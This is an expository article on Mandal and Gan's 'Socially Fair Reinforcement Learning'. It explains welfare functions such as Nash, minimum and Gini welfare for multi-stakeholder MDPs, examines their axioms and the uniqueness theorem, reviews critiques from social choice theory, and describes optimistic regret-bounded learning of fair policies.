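# Debmalya Mandal and Jiarui Gan on socially fair reinforcement learning

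## One policy, several reward functions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns to make a sequence of decisions by acting and observing the rewards that follow. In the standard theory, a single reward function scores every action in every situation, and the algorithm aims to collect as much reward as possible. But many decisions affect several people, who may want different things. For example, a charity with a fixed number of phone calls to make each week must choose a single course of action that affects people with many different interests.

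In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Debmalya Mandal and Jiarui Gan asked what a single policy should maximise in that situation and how an algorithm could learn such a policy. Mandal was then at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems and is now an assistant professor at the University of Warwick, according to Mandal's university page, *Debmalya Mandal*; Gan was at the University of Oxford. The paper, which first appeared in 2022, contains theorems but no experiments. Mandal and Gan call the affected parties "agents", but "stakeholders" describes them better, since each has a reward function and only the learner, which is the algorithm, chooses actions.

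Mandal and Gan motivate the question with two cases from public health. They argue that vaccine distribution should put the interests of vulnerable people first. In maternal and child healthcare, they write, researchers have found that maximising the minimum reward gives better fairness guarantees. The works they cite fit these descriptions only loosely. In *Controlling Graph Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning and Graph Neural Networks* (2020), Meirom, Maron and colleagues trained a system to decide whom to test during an epidemic. They assumed that vaccination was unavailable and aimed to keep down the total number of infections.

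The maternal health study, *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021), was a field trial with ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers, many of whom stop listening. The trial covered 23,003 women over seven weeks. In one group, an algorithm picked about 225 women a week for a call from staff, and that group had roughly 30% fewer drops in engagement than the others. The algorithm maximised total engagement without considering the minimum, so the trial is not evidence for maximising minimum welfare. In the first week, the algorithm chose women from only four clusters, while a simple rota drew on 20. This shows how an efficient allocation passes over people whom a call is less likely to help, which is the worry behind Mandal and Gan's question.

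### The model

Mandal and Gan work with an episodic Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice with S states and A actions. Each episode starts in a state drawn from a distribution ρ and lasts a fixed number of steps, the horizon H. At each step the learner sees the state s and takes an action a. The process then moves to state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′), regardless of earlier states and actions. Each of the n stakeholders receives a reward between 0 and 1 for that step, written rᵢ(s, a) for stakeholder i.

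A policy π gives, for each step and each state, a probability for every action. It may change from step to step, and it may randomise. Its value to stakeholder i is the total reward that i can expect from one episode:

Vᵢ(π) = E[rᵢ(s₁, a₁) + rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … + rᵢ(s_H, a_H)]

A policy produces a list of n values, each between 0 and H, and the fairness problem is to rank these lists.

Most of the mathematics runs on a second description of a policy, its occupancy measure. For each step h, state s and action a, the number qₕ(s, a) is the probability that the policy is in s at step h and takes a there. Values follow directly:

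Vᵢ = Σ qₕ(s, a) · rᵢ(s, a)

where the sum runs over all steps, states and actions. This expression is linear in q. Mix two occupancy measures half and half, and every stakeholder's value lands exactly halfway between the two old ones.

Values are not linear in the policy itself, because the chance of reaching a state depends on earlier choices, and probabilities along a path multiply. For example, a learner might have to open a door and then pick up a reward of 1 behind it. A policy that always does both has value 1, and a policy that never does either has value 0. Averaging their action probabilities in each state gives a policy that opens the door half the time and, once through, picks up the reward half the time, so its value is 1/4. Averaging their occupancy measures instead gives a value of 1/2, because the corresponding policy opens the door half the time and, once through, always picks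 up the reward.

Going back from q to a policy is simple. In state s at step h, the policy takes action a with probability qₕ(s, a) divided by the total of qₕ(s, b) over all actions b. If the policy never reaches the state, any choice will do, and Mandal and Gan use equal probabilities. The valid occupancy measures are also easy to describe. They are non-negative, their total on each state at step 1 equals ρ(s), and from then on the probability of being in a state equals the probability that flows into it from the step before:

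Σₐ qₕ₊₁(s, a) = Σ qₕ(s′, a) · P(s′, a, s), with the second sum over all s′ and a

All these conditions are linear, so the valid measures form a convex set with flat sides. Every value is a linear function on that set. An algorithm can search the set and then convert the answer into a policy.

### Four welfare functions

A welfare function turns the list of values into one number to maximise. A small example shows how the main candidates differ. It has one state and ten steps per episode. Action a gives a reward of 1 to the first stakeholder only, and action b gives a reward of 0.5 to the second only. A policy that takes a in a fraction x of the steps has values V₁ = 10x and V₂ = 5(1 − x).

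The utilitarian sum, V₁ + … + Vₙ, is 5 + 5x. It is highest at x = 1, where the first stakeholder gets 10 and the second gets nothing. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, use similar numbers to make the usual objection that the sum ranks values of 10 and 0 above values of 4 and 4. Mandal and Gan study the other three but not the sum, which they say violates basic axioms.

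Minimum welfare is the value of the worst-off stakeholder, min Vᵢ. In the example it rises with x until the two stakeholders' values are equal, at 10x = 5(1 − x), and then falls. The policy that maximizes it therefore plays *a* with probability 1/3 and gives each stakeholder 3.33.

Generalized Gini welfare sorts the values from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum, w₁V₍₁₎ + w₂V₍₂₎ + … + wₙV₍ₙ₎, where V₍₁₎ is the lowest value. The weights are non-negative, add up to 1 and never increase from one value to the next, so the worst-off stakeholder counts for at least as much as anyone else. It equals minimum welfare when w₁ = 1, and when the weights are equal it is the average, which ranks policies as the sum does. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) adopted it with positive, strictly decreasing weights, partly because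 it then favours any transfer from a better-off user to a worse-off one, as long as the transfer leaves the total unchanged and does not reverse their positions.

That proviso about the total matters in the example, where each unit the first stakeholder gives up yields the second only half a unit. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, Gini welfare is 1.25 + 6.25x up to x = 1/3 and 3.75 − 1.25x beyond it, so the best choice is x = 1/3, the same as for minimum welfare. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 3 + x beyond x = 1/3, so it keeps rising until x = 1, where the second stakeholder again gets nothing. The best choice switches at w₁ = 2/3, where every x from 1/3 to 1 ties. At any other w₁, the maximum is either where the two values are equal or at the end where one of them is zero, because Gini welfare is piecewise linear. Whoever sets the weights therefore has a large influence on the outcome,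 and a small change near w₁ = 2/3 can switch it from equal values to nothing for the second stakeholder.

Nash welfare is the product of the values, V₁ × V₂ × … × Vₙ. Fan and colleagues, among others, take the n-th root, which gives the geometric mean and is maximized by the same policy. In the example, the product is 50x(1 − x), which is largest at x = 1/2, where the values are 5 and 2.5. At that point, a small shift towards a raises the first value by the same percentage as it lowers the second.

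| Welfare function | Best x | First stakeholder | Second stakeholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Minimum welfare | 1/3 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Gini welfare, weights 0.75 and 0.25 | 1/3 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Gini welfare, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Nash welfare | 1/2 | 5 | 2.5 |

Nash welfare typically gives a result between those of the sum and minimum welfare. In an example from *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023), two groups share two units of a resource. Maximising the sum leads to outcomes of 1 and 12, maximising minimum welfare to 5 and 4, and maximising Nash welfare to 3 and 8. The paper is about digital health, where a programme must ration blood-sugar monitors among groups of patients. In their diabetes simulation, Killian, Jain and colleagues found policies that were three times more balanced than the previous state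 of the art and still achieved 90% of the largest possible efficiency gain. They also found that when groups differ in size, maximising Nash welfare directs resources heavily towards the small ones. Dividing each group's value by its headcount does not help, because this only multiplies the product by a constant and leaves the best policy unchanged, so they had to correct for group size in the algorithm.

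Some of these optima require a randomised policy. A policy that plays the same action at every step leaves one stakeholder with zero, which makes both minimum welfare and Nash welfare zero. Alternating between the actions helps, and playing each five times reaches the Nash optimum without randomness. The minimum-welfare optimum, however, plays action a an average of three and a third times in ten, which only a randomised policy can achieve. Siddique and colleagues make the general point that a deterministic policy is enough for one reward function, while a fair objective may require a randomised policy.

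Averages can also hide unfairness. Mandal and Gan apply the welfare function to expected values, so what happens in any particular episode does not count. Suppose a learner tossed a coin before each episode and then played either a or b throughout. The expected values would be 5 and 2.5, as at the Nash optimum, yet every episode would leave someone with nothing. For this reason, Fan and colleagues maximise expected welfare instead, computing the welfare of each episode first and averaging afterwards. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that only the welfare of expected returns can guarantee fairness, because the welfare function is nonlinear. Nonlinearity explains why the two objectives differ, but which is fairer seems to depend on the case. People who live through many episodes may reasonably care about their average, whereas a patient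 who goes through only one has no later episode to make up for a bad outcome.

Mandal and Gan's choice, the welfare of expected values, has a large computational advantage because an efficient method exists for it. Fan and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best expected Nash welfare unless P = NP, even when every transition is deterministic. Their proof turns the problem of dividing indivisible goods into an MDP in which one item comes up at each step and the action is to choose who receives it.

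### Computing the best policy when the MDP is known

Ordinary reinforcement learning can work backwards from the last step, choosing the best action in each state given the best continuation. This needs a single total that builds up step by step. Of the four objectives, only the utilitarian sum has one, since the learner can add the n reward functions and treat the sum as one stakeholder's reward. Agarwal and Aggarwal (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Joint Optimization of Multiple Rewards*, give a simple example of the difficulty with the others. If one user has had the whole resource until the last step, fairness requires giving it to the other user at the last step, but the learner can't tell this from the current state alone.

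Occupancy measures avoid this problem. For the sum, the learner maximises Σ qₕ(s, a) · [r₁(s, a) + … + rₙ(s, a)] over the valid measures. This is a linear program (a linear objective under linear constraints), which standard software solves efficiently. For minimum welfare, Mandal and Gan add a variable t and maximise it subject to Vᵢ(q) ≥ t for every stakeholder i. In the example, the constraints are t ≤ 10x and t ≤ 5(1 − x), and the largest t that satisfies both is 3.33.

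The same approach works for Gini welfare, even though the order of the stakeholders changes with the policy. It relies on an identity that Siddique and colleagues also use. The weighted sum is lowest when the largest weight goes to the smallest value, the second largest to the second smallest, and so on. Gini welfare is therefore the minimum over all assignments of weights to stakeholders, and the learner can again maximise t, with one linear constraint per assignment. That means two constraints for two stakeholders and 3,628,800 for ten.

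Mandal and Gan avoid listing every constraint by using the ellipsoid method, an algorithm for linear programs that needs only a quick test of each candidate solution. The test must either confirm that every constraint holds or produce one that fails. Given a candidate q and t, the learner computes the n values, sorts them in ascending order, applies the weights in order and compares the weighted sum with t. If the sum is at least t, every other assignment of the weights passes too, because its sum is at least as large. Otherwise, the learner has found a violated constraint. The paper's appendix mistakenly sorts the values from highest to lowest, and that version of the test can accept a candidate that violates a constraint. With x = 1 and weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the values are 10 and 0. The descending order gives 7.5, so a candidate with t = 7 would pass, although the true Gini welfare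 is 2.5. The definition in the main text has the right order, and the method works as intended with ascending values.

For Nash welfare, Mandal and Gan maximise the sum of logarithms, log V₁(q) + … + log Vₙ(q), over the same set. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing which policy is best. It also makes the objective concave, so any local maximum is global and standard methods can approach it efficiently. Mandal and Gan describe all three fair objectives in the main text as solvable by linear programming, but this one is a concave program, as the appendix makes clear. In the example, the derivative of log 10x + log 5(1 − x) is 1/x − 1/(1 − x), which is zero at x = 1/2. The method requires a policy that gives everyone a positive value, because otherwise every product is zero and all policies have the same Nash welfare.

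### Earlier and later objectives

Mandal and Gan note that earlier work on fair reinforcement learning mostly used minimum or Gini welfare. According to Agarwal and Aggarwal, Zhang and Shah solved the minimum-welfare problem by linear programming in 2014, and Siddique and colleagues brought Gini welfare into deep reinforcement learning in 2020. An exception is Agarwal and Aggarwal's own method, which covers a broad class of concave objectives. They tested it on proportional fairness, the logarithmic form of Nash welfare, in scheduling users of a mobile-phone base station.

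The closest forerunner is *Fair Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hossain, Micha and Shah, 2021). A bandit problem is the one-state case, in which actions yield rewards but never change the situation. In the paper's example, four people out of ten benefit only from the first action and six only from the second. A policy that maximizes the sum of their rewards always plays the second action, while one that maximizes Nash welfare plays the first 40% of the time and the second 60%, in proportion to the size of each group. Mandal and Gan extend the Nash welfare objective to problems in which actions also affect the next state, and they defend it with axioms.

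Bandit research still uses Nash welfare, for instance in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026), but Nash welfare has not replaced Gini welfare elsewhere. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* adopts Gini welfare as its "canonical choice". Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) also adopt Gini welfare in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, and cite Mandal and Gan among the works that have studied or used it.

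## Why the axioms select Nash welfare

Mandal and Gan defend Nash welfare with a method common in economics. They list four conditions that a reasonable welfare function should meet and prove that only Nash welfare meets them all. Three of the conditions are mild, and even the utilitarian sum satisfies them. The conditions single out Nash welfare almost entirely because of the fourth, the independence axiom, so the argument for Nash welfare is about as strong as the argument for that axiom.

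### The four axioms

W(π; r) denotes the welfare of policy π when the stakeholders have reward functions r = (r₁, …, rₙ), and Vᵢ(π; r) denotes the value of π to stakeholder i.

Pareto optimality requires welfare to rise whenever a change of policy helps at least one stakeholder and hurts none. Formally, if Vᵢ(π; r) ≥ Vᵢ(π′; r) for every stakeholder i, with strict inequality for at least one, then W(π; r) > W(π′; r).

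The independence axiom, which Mandal and Gan call "independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality", compares two pairs of policies, possibly under different rewards. Suppose that for every stakeholder i

Vᵢ(π₁; r) / Vᵢ(π₂; r) = Vᵢ(π̃₁; r̃) / Vᵢ(π̃₂; r̃)

Then W(π₁; r) ≥ W(π₂; r) exactly when W(π̃₁; r̃) ≥ W(π̃₂; r̃). If a change of policy doubles one person's value and cuts another's by a third, whether the change is an improvement depends only on those two ratios, not on how much either person had to begin with.

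Anonymity means that W stays the same when stakeholders swap reward functions, so no stakeholder counts for more because of who they are.

The continuity axiom requires that if W(π₁; r) ≥ W(π₂; r) ≥ W(π₃; r), then for some α between 0 and 1, the policy with occupancy measure αq₁ + (1 − α)q₃ has exactly the welfare of π₂. Mandal and Gan mix occupancy measures because values are not linear in the policy. They warn that a mixture of the policies themselves might never reach the welfare of π₂, but this can't happen if welfare varies continuously with the values. In the earlier door example, a policy that takes each of the two steps with probability α has value α², which still covers every level between 0 and 1 as α varies. The advantage of mixing occupancy measures is that the value becomes α itself, which makes mixtures easy to calculate in the proof.

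### How the other welfare functions fail

The paper's appendix tests the independence axiom on a process with one state and two actions. The first stakeholder gets 1 from action a and nothing from b. The second gets 1/4 from a and 3/4 from b. Policy π₁ plays the actions equally often, which gives each stakeholder a value of H/2. Policy π₂ plays a three-quarters of the time, which gives the first stakeholder 3H/4 and the second 3H/8.

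Multiplying the second stakeholder's rewards by 4 changes the values to H/2 and 2H under π₁, and to 3H/4 and 3H/2 under π₂. Each stakeholder's ratio between the two policies stays the same, so the axiom requires the same ranking. (A reward of 3 is outside the model's range, but dividing everyone's rewards by 3 fixes that without affecting the result.) With H = 1, the comparison is as follows.

| Welfare function | Original rewards, π₁ against π₂ | After multiplying by 4, π₁ against π₂ |
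|---|---|---|
| Minimum welfare | 0.5 > 0.375 | 0.5 < 0.75 |
| Utilitarian sum | 1 < 1.125 | 2.5 > 2.25 |
| Nash welfare | 0.25 < 0.281 | 1 < 1.125 |

Minimum welfare and the sum both reverse. Nash welfare can't, because the multiplication puts the same factor of 4 into both products.

Under Gini welfare, the ranking of π₁ and π₂ reverses for almost every choice of weights. If w₂, the weight on the better-off stakeholder, is below 1/3, π₁ ranks higher before the change and π₂ ranks higher after it. If w₂ is above 1/3, the opposite happens. At exactly 1/3, the policies tie both times. Mandal and Gan give a separate example for that case, but with its printed numbers π₂ ranks higher under both sets of rewards. Their conclusion still holds, because the original example works if the second stakeholder's rewards are doubled instead of quadrupled. The tie then becomes a lead for π₂, 0.75 to 0.67,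 which also violates the axiom.

Minimum welfare also fails Pareto optimality. If action a gives both stakeholders 1, and b gives 1 to the first and 2 to the second, switching to b helps the second without hurting the first, yet the minimum stays the same. The usual fix is the leximin rule, which breaks ties by comparing the second-lowest values, then the third-lowest, and so on. But Moulin points out in *Cardinal Welfarism*, a textbook chapter on fair division, that no function that assigns a single number to each list of values can represent leximin.

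The name of the independence axiom makes these failures look worse than they are. Independence of irrelevant alternatives ordinarily means that the ranking of two options does not depend on what other options exist. Minimum welfare, Gini welfare and the sum all satisfy that condition, since each ranks two policies by their values alone. They fail the much stronger requirement that only ratios count.

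### The uniqueness theorem

Mandal and Gan's Theorem 5 shows that when every state offers at least four actions, any welfare function W that satisfies the four axioms is an increasing function of Nash welfare, so it ranks all policies as Nash welfare does. The proof adapts a theorem that Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura published in 1979 for one-off social decisions. The extension to sequences of decisions is new.

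The proof begins by replacing policies with lists of numbers. Let x and y be two lists of positive numbers, with one entry per stakeholder. Suppose action a gives stakeholder i a reward of xᵢ in every state, and action b gives a reward of yᵢ. Then x ranks at least as high as y if always playing a has at least as much welfare as always playing b. By the independence axiom, the ranking depends only on the ratios xᵢ/yᵢ, so it doesn't matter which two actions are used or what rewards the other actions give.

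The next step is to give each list x a score, F(x). If λ₁ is larger than every entry of x, and λ₀ is positive and smaller than every entry, then by Pareto optimality giving everyone λ₁ is better than x and giving everyone λ₀ is worse. By continuity, some mixture of the two, which gives everyone αλ₁ + (1 − α)λ₀, is exactly as good as x. That amount is F(x). For Nash welfare it is the geometric mean, so values of 5 and 2.5 are as good as about 3.54 each. Comparing two lists with the two that give everyone the same amount takes four actions, which is why the theorem has its condition.

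Mandal and Gan then apply a lemma from Osborne's *Irrelevant Alternatives and Social Welfare* (1976). Suppose that multiplying each person's entries in both x and y by a positive factor, which may differ from person to person, never changes which list has the higher score. The independence axiom guarantees this, since the factors cancel in the ratios. According to the lemma, F must then be an increasing function of

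x₁^c₁ × x₂^c₂ × … × xₙ^cₙ

for some non-negative exponents c₁, …, cₙ. Logarithms make this easier to see. Multiplying an entry by a factor shifts its logarithm by a constant, so the ranking must look the same from every point in the space of logarithms. Lists that are equally good therefore lie on parallel flat surfaces, which means that the score depends on a weighted sum of the logarithms.

Anonymity requires the exponents to be equal, because a larger exponent would give one stakeholder more influence than another. With equal exponents, policies are ranked by the product of the stakeholders' values. To extend this result to arbitrary policies π₁ and π₂, Mandal and Gan construct rewards under which always playing a gives everyone their value under π₁ and always playing b gives everyone their value under π₂. The independence axiom then implies that π₁ and π₂ are ranked the same way as always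 playing a and always playing b.

### A guarantee for every stakeholder

Theorem 6 is a separate argument for Nash welfare. If some policy gives everyone a positive value, then the Nash policy gives each stakeholder at least 1/n of what they would get under the policy that maximises minimum welfare.

The proof actually establishes more. At the Nash optimum, no small move towards another policy can raise the product. Because the valid occupancy measures form a convex set, it follows that for any policy π

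V₁(π)/V₁(π*) + … + Vₙ(π)/Vₙ(π*) ≤ n

where π* is the Nash policy. None of the terms is negative, so none can exceed n. Each stakeholder therefore gets at least 1/n of the most that any policy could give them, which is what they could count on if the stakeholders took turns choosing the policy. In the two-action example from the previous section, the Nash policy gives the stakeholders 5 and 2.5, exactly half of their maximum values of 10 and 5. The minimum-welfare policy gives the first stakeholder only a third of 10.

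Mandal and Gan also show that the bound can't be improved. In their example, action b gives everyone a small reward δ, while action a gives δⁿ to the first stakeholder and 1 to everyone else. Maximising minimum welfare means always playing b. With two stakeholders and δ = 0.1, the Nash policy plays each action half the time, so the second stakeholder's reward per step rises from 0.1 to 0.55 while the first's falls from 0.1 to 0.055. As δ shrinks, the first stakeholder keeps a fraction of the earlier reward that approaches 1/2, or 1/n with n stakeholders. With a hundred stakeholders, the bound guarantees only 1% of that reward.

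### Units and zeros

Under the independence axiom, each person's unit of measurement is arbitrary. Moulin illustrates when this is attractive with people who share a radio and differ in how strongly they like their favourite station. Under the sum, people benefit from exaggerating their enjoyment, and under minimum welfare they benefit from understating it. Under Nash welfare, neither has any effect. Moulin notes that independence of individual scales singles out Nash welfare among all welfare functions of this kind, and that a parallel condition, independence of individual zeros, singles out the sum. The choice between the two therefore depends on whether one ignores the units or the zeros of people's scales.

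The policy that maximizes Nash welfare doesn't depend on the units of each stakeholder's rewards, but it does depend on where their zero is set. In the two-action example, the second stakeholder gets nothing from a and 0.5 from b. If we add 0.5 to both of these rewards, the second stakeholder still prefers b by the same amount, but the product changes from 10x × 5(1 − x) to 10x × (10 − 5x), where x is the fraction of steps that play a. Its maximum moves from x = 1/2 to x = 1, so the learner never plays b. The shift doesn't change the policy that maximizes the sum, but it moves the best x for minimum welfare from 1/3 to 2/3.

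Zero has a clear meaning for some quantities, such as the number of health messages a woman listens to, but for others it has to be chosen. Moulin considers where to put a public facility along a street of length 1. Utility falls with distance, but Nash welfare needs positive numbers, so someone must decide what distance counts as zero utility. One option is a distance of 1 for everyone, and another is the farthest the facility could be from each person's home. If one resident lives at the end of the street and another in the middle, the first option puts the facility halfway between them, while the second puts it at the home of the resident in the middle. Nash welfare therefore removes one opportunity for manipulation but leaves another, because, as Moulin observes, people can always gain under it by raising the level that counts as their zero.

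The main result of Osborne's 1976 paper is an impossibility theorem for utilities with neither a fixed zero nor a fixed unit, when the ranking of options may not depend on anything outside the set being ranked. An arbitrary zero is therefore a problem for more than Nash welfare. Mandal and Gan avoid it by treating a reward of zero as meaningful rather than arbitrary. This substantive assumption is harder to defend when a system infers rewards from people's comparisons.

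Zero values create another difficulty, because they make Nash welfare violate Pareto optimality as Mandal and Gan state it, contrary to their Proposition 14. The lists (0, 5) and (0, 2) both have a product of 0, although the first is better for one person and worse for nobody. Their uniqueness proof uses only strictly positive lists, and the ratios in the independence axiom are undefined when the denominator is zero. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, proved that once zeros are allowed, no continuous ranking can combine this strict form of Pareto optimality with independence of individual units. A weaker form, which applies only when everyone gains, is compatible with zeros. If values may also be negative, even the weaker form leaves only dictatorial rules. Nebel (2023) gave a simpler proof of this result in *Strong dictatorship via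 ratio-scale measurable utilities*. Theorem 5 is therefore sound for positive values, but it does not extend to problems with both rewards and penalties.

Values close to zero are also awkward. Ng (1981), in *Bentham or Nash?*, objected that a tiny change for someone with very low welfare can outweigh enormous changes for others. Under Nash welfare, raising one person from 0.01 to 0.02 offsets cutting another from 10 to 5. This priority may be reasonable if the low number reflects severe deprivation, but it is hard to justify if the number reflects a noisy estimate or a careless choice of zero point.

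### When the worst-off should come first

The case for minimum or Gini welfare starts by rejecting the independence axiom. Suppose the rewards in the appendix's example are months of good health. Under the original rewards, π₂ leaves the second stakeholder worst off. After the multiplication by 4, the second is far healthier and the first is worst off. Anyone who gives priority to the worst-off should want the ranking to change. The independence axiom rules this out because, under it, one person's level can't be compared with another's.

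This is in tension with Mandal and Gan's own motivation. They write that vaccine distribution should put vulnerable people first, but identifying the vulnerable means comparing how well off people are. Moulin distinguishes tastes from needs. When a radio plays music, sharing the time in proportion to each station's number of fans seems fair. When five people are away from home and each station carries the news from one person's town, equal access makes more sense. Moulin applies the same reasoning to choosing where to build a swimming pool, where total travel matters most, and a police station, where the most distant resident has a stronger claim.

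In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique and colleagues choose Gini welfare because it satisfies efficiency (Pareto optimality), impartiality (anonymity), and equity, which means that a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person raises welfare. But Nash welfare also has all three properties for positive values. The advantage of Gini welfare is that its weights make explicit how much priority the worst-off receive.

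Even when stakeholders' values are comparable, Gini welfare has another defect, which is that its ranking of two policies can depend on someone who is equally well off under both. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, applied from the lowest value to the highest, and two policies give the first two stakeholders (2, 9) and (4, 4). A third stakeholder gets the same value under both. If that value is 0, Gini welfare is 1.5 for the first policy and 1.6 for the second. If it is 10, Gini welfare is 4.9 and 4.6, so the ranking reverses. Moulin treats independence of unconcerned people as central to comparing welfare, because without it someone must first decide whose welfare to include. The sum, leximin and, for positive values, Nash welfare all satisfy this condition.

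### Expected or realised welfare

Mandal and Gan apply the welfare function to expected values, a choice built into their axioms. Suppose an episode has a single step and three actions. Action a gives 1 to the first stakeholder and nothing to the second, b does the reverse, and c gives 0.4 to each. Tossing a fair coin to choose between a and b gives each stakeholder an expected value of 0.5, so the geometric mean of the expected values is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for c. But one stakeholder always gets nothing from the coin toss, so the geometric mean of the realised rewards is always 0, and c is better by that measure.

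Fan and colleagues prefer expected welfare for this reason. They point out that if the welfare function is concave, as the geometric mean is, expected welfare is at most the welfare of expected returns, by Jensen's inequality. A policy with high expected welfare therefore also has high welfare of expected returns.

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* takes the opposite view, and removing c gives a good argument for it. The learner must now give a single indivisible item to one of two people. Expected Nash welfare is 0 for every policy, so by that measure tossing a coin is no better than always favouring the first person. The Nash welfare of expected returns is highest for the fair coin, which most people would choose.

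The axioms can't settle this dispute, because the independence axiom excludes expected welfare. If we add an action d that gives 0.5 to each stakeholder, it has the same expected values as the coin toss, so the axiom requires both to rank the same way against c. But expected Nash welfare ranks d above c and the coin toss below c. Anyone who thinks the coin toss is worse than d must therefore reject the axiom before reaching Theorem 5.

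### Choosing without agreeing on a welfare function

A weaker set of axioms leaves room for disagreement. Moulin keeps independence of unconcerned people, continuity and the principle that transfers to the worse-off should not lower welfare. But he requires the ranking to survive only a change of unit that applies to everyone at once, such as a switch from dollars to cents. These conditions, together with monotonicity and symmetry, lead to a family of rules that one can write as power means:

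Mₚ = ((V₁ᵖ + … + Vₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1

At p = 1, the power mean is the average, which ranks policies the same way as the sum. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p goes to −∞ it becomes minimum welfare. Lower values of p give more priority to the worst-off. In the two-action example, as p falls from 1, the best policy moves gradually from the one that maximizes the sum toward the one that maximizes minimum welfare.

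| p | Best x | First stakeholder | Second stakeholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ (minimum welfare) | 0.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| −1 | 0.41 | 4.14 | 2.93 |
| 0 (Nash welfare) | 0.50 | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 6.67 | 1.67 |
| 1 (average) | 1.00 | 10.00 | 0 |

*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) proposes computing a small set of policies that covers the whole family, so that people can compare outcomes instead of arguing about p. It defines an α-approximate portfolio as a set in which, for every p up to 1, at least one policy achieves at least a fraction α of the highest possible welfare. In the two-action example, the Nash policy alone is a portfolio with α = 0.75, because it reaches 75% of the maximum at both ends of the family and more in between. This is a practical argument for Nash welfare as a compromise.

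Their algorithm starts at a value of p low enough that the best policy for it is also nearly optimal for minimum welfare. It then searches for a larger p at which the current policy is still good enough, adds the best policy for that p to the portfolio, and repeats until p reaches 1. The size of the portfolio grows at most in proportion to ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. This bound does not depend on the number of stakeholders, but it requires every reward to be positive and becomes useless as the smallest reward approaches zero.

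The method works with either expected or realised welfare. Kim and colleagues applied it to a public health programme in which staff must decide which participants to contact. With α = 0.6, they obtained three policies that favoured different age and education groups. This guarantee is loose, since someone who has settled on a value of p may find that the best of the three policies achieves only 60% of the welfare possible for that p. Siddique and colleagues take a similar approach to Gini welfare, training one network to produce fair policies for many preference weights.

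## Learning a fair policy and what it costs

The programs that compute a fair policy need the transition probabilities P. A learner that does not know them has to estimate them by acting, and until its estimates are good it will play policies that are less fair than they could be. Regret adds up this loss. If W is the welfare function, π* a policy that maximises it and πₜ the policy that the learner plays in episode t, the regret over T episodes is

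Reg(T) = [W(π*) − W(π₁)] + … + [W(π*) − W(π_T)]

Here W(πₜ) is the welfare of πₜ under the true transition probabilities. If regret grows in proportion to √T, the average loss per episode shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and halving that loss takes four times as many episodes. Mandal and Gan assume the learner knows the reward functions and must learn only P. Their appendix extends the method to unknown rewards, with regret growing at the same rate.

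### Why planning one step at a time fails

Standard planning methods such as policy iteration improve a policy one action at a time. Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning*, use small examples to show why this fails. Suppose action a always gives 1 to the first stakeholder, action b always gives 1 to the second, and the goal is to maximise minimum welfare over an endless process. The best fixed policy tosses a fair coin at every step. Policy iteration instead picks the best action now, assuming that the current policy takes over afterwards. If the current policy always plays a, the first stakeholder already has high welfare, so the method switches to always playing b, and in the next round it switches back. When future rewards carry enough weight, it alternates between these two unfair policies for ever and never finds the coin toss.

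The right action can also depend on where the process began. Suppose the first stakeholder gets a reward of 3 before the choice between a and b arises, and each step's rewards count 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. To give both stakeholders equal value, the learner must then choose a one-third of the time. If the second stakeholder had received that early reward instead, the learner would have to choose a two-thirds of the time in the same state.

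Letting the stakeholders take turns at exploring does not help either. If a third action gives each of them 2/3, it is the best compromise, but neither has a reason to try it. Cousins and colleagues conclude that one can judge only whole policies, not single actions. At each step their learner must either explore or announce a nearly optimal policy, and they bound the number of exploration steps. Mandal and Gan also judge whole policies, which the learner fixes at the start of each episode.

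### Planning with the most favourable model

Before each episode, Mandal and Gan's learner estimates P from its own experience. The estimate P̂(s, a, s′) is the share of past visits to state s with action a that led to s′. The learner then forms a confidence set of models that are still plausible. A model P belongs to the set if, for every s and a, the differences |P(s, a, s′) − P̂(s, a, s′)| add up to at most

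ε(s, a) = √(4S log(SAt/δ) / N(s, a))

where N(s, a) is the number of visits so far and δ is a small probability of error. From this set the learner picks the model and the policy that together give the highest welfare. It plays that policy for one episode, updates its counts and starts again.

The set is wide at first. With ten states, two actions, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 past episodes, ε is about 2.5 for a state-action pair that the learner has tried 100 times. Two distributions can differ by at most 2, so the set still excludes no distribution for that pair. After 10,000 tries, ε is about 0.25.

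This optimism makes the learner explore without a separate exploration rule. The policy is nearly optimal if the favourable model is nearly right. If the model has errors that substantially affect the policy's welfare, the policy visits the states where they occur, and the new data shrink the set. As long as the true model is in the set, the welfare of πₜ under the favourable model is at least W(π*), so the regret of an episode is at most the gap between that welfare and the welfare of πₜ under the true model.

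To choose the model and the policy together, Mandal and Gan plan in an extended MDP, where each action pairs an ordinary action with a plausible distribution over next states. In effect, the learner also chooses the distribution over next states from within the confidence set. The program for occupancy measures still applies, but it now has infinitely many variables, because it needs one for every such pair and there are infinitely many plausible distributions.

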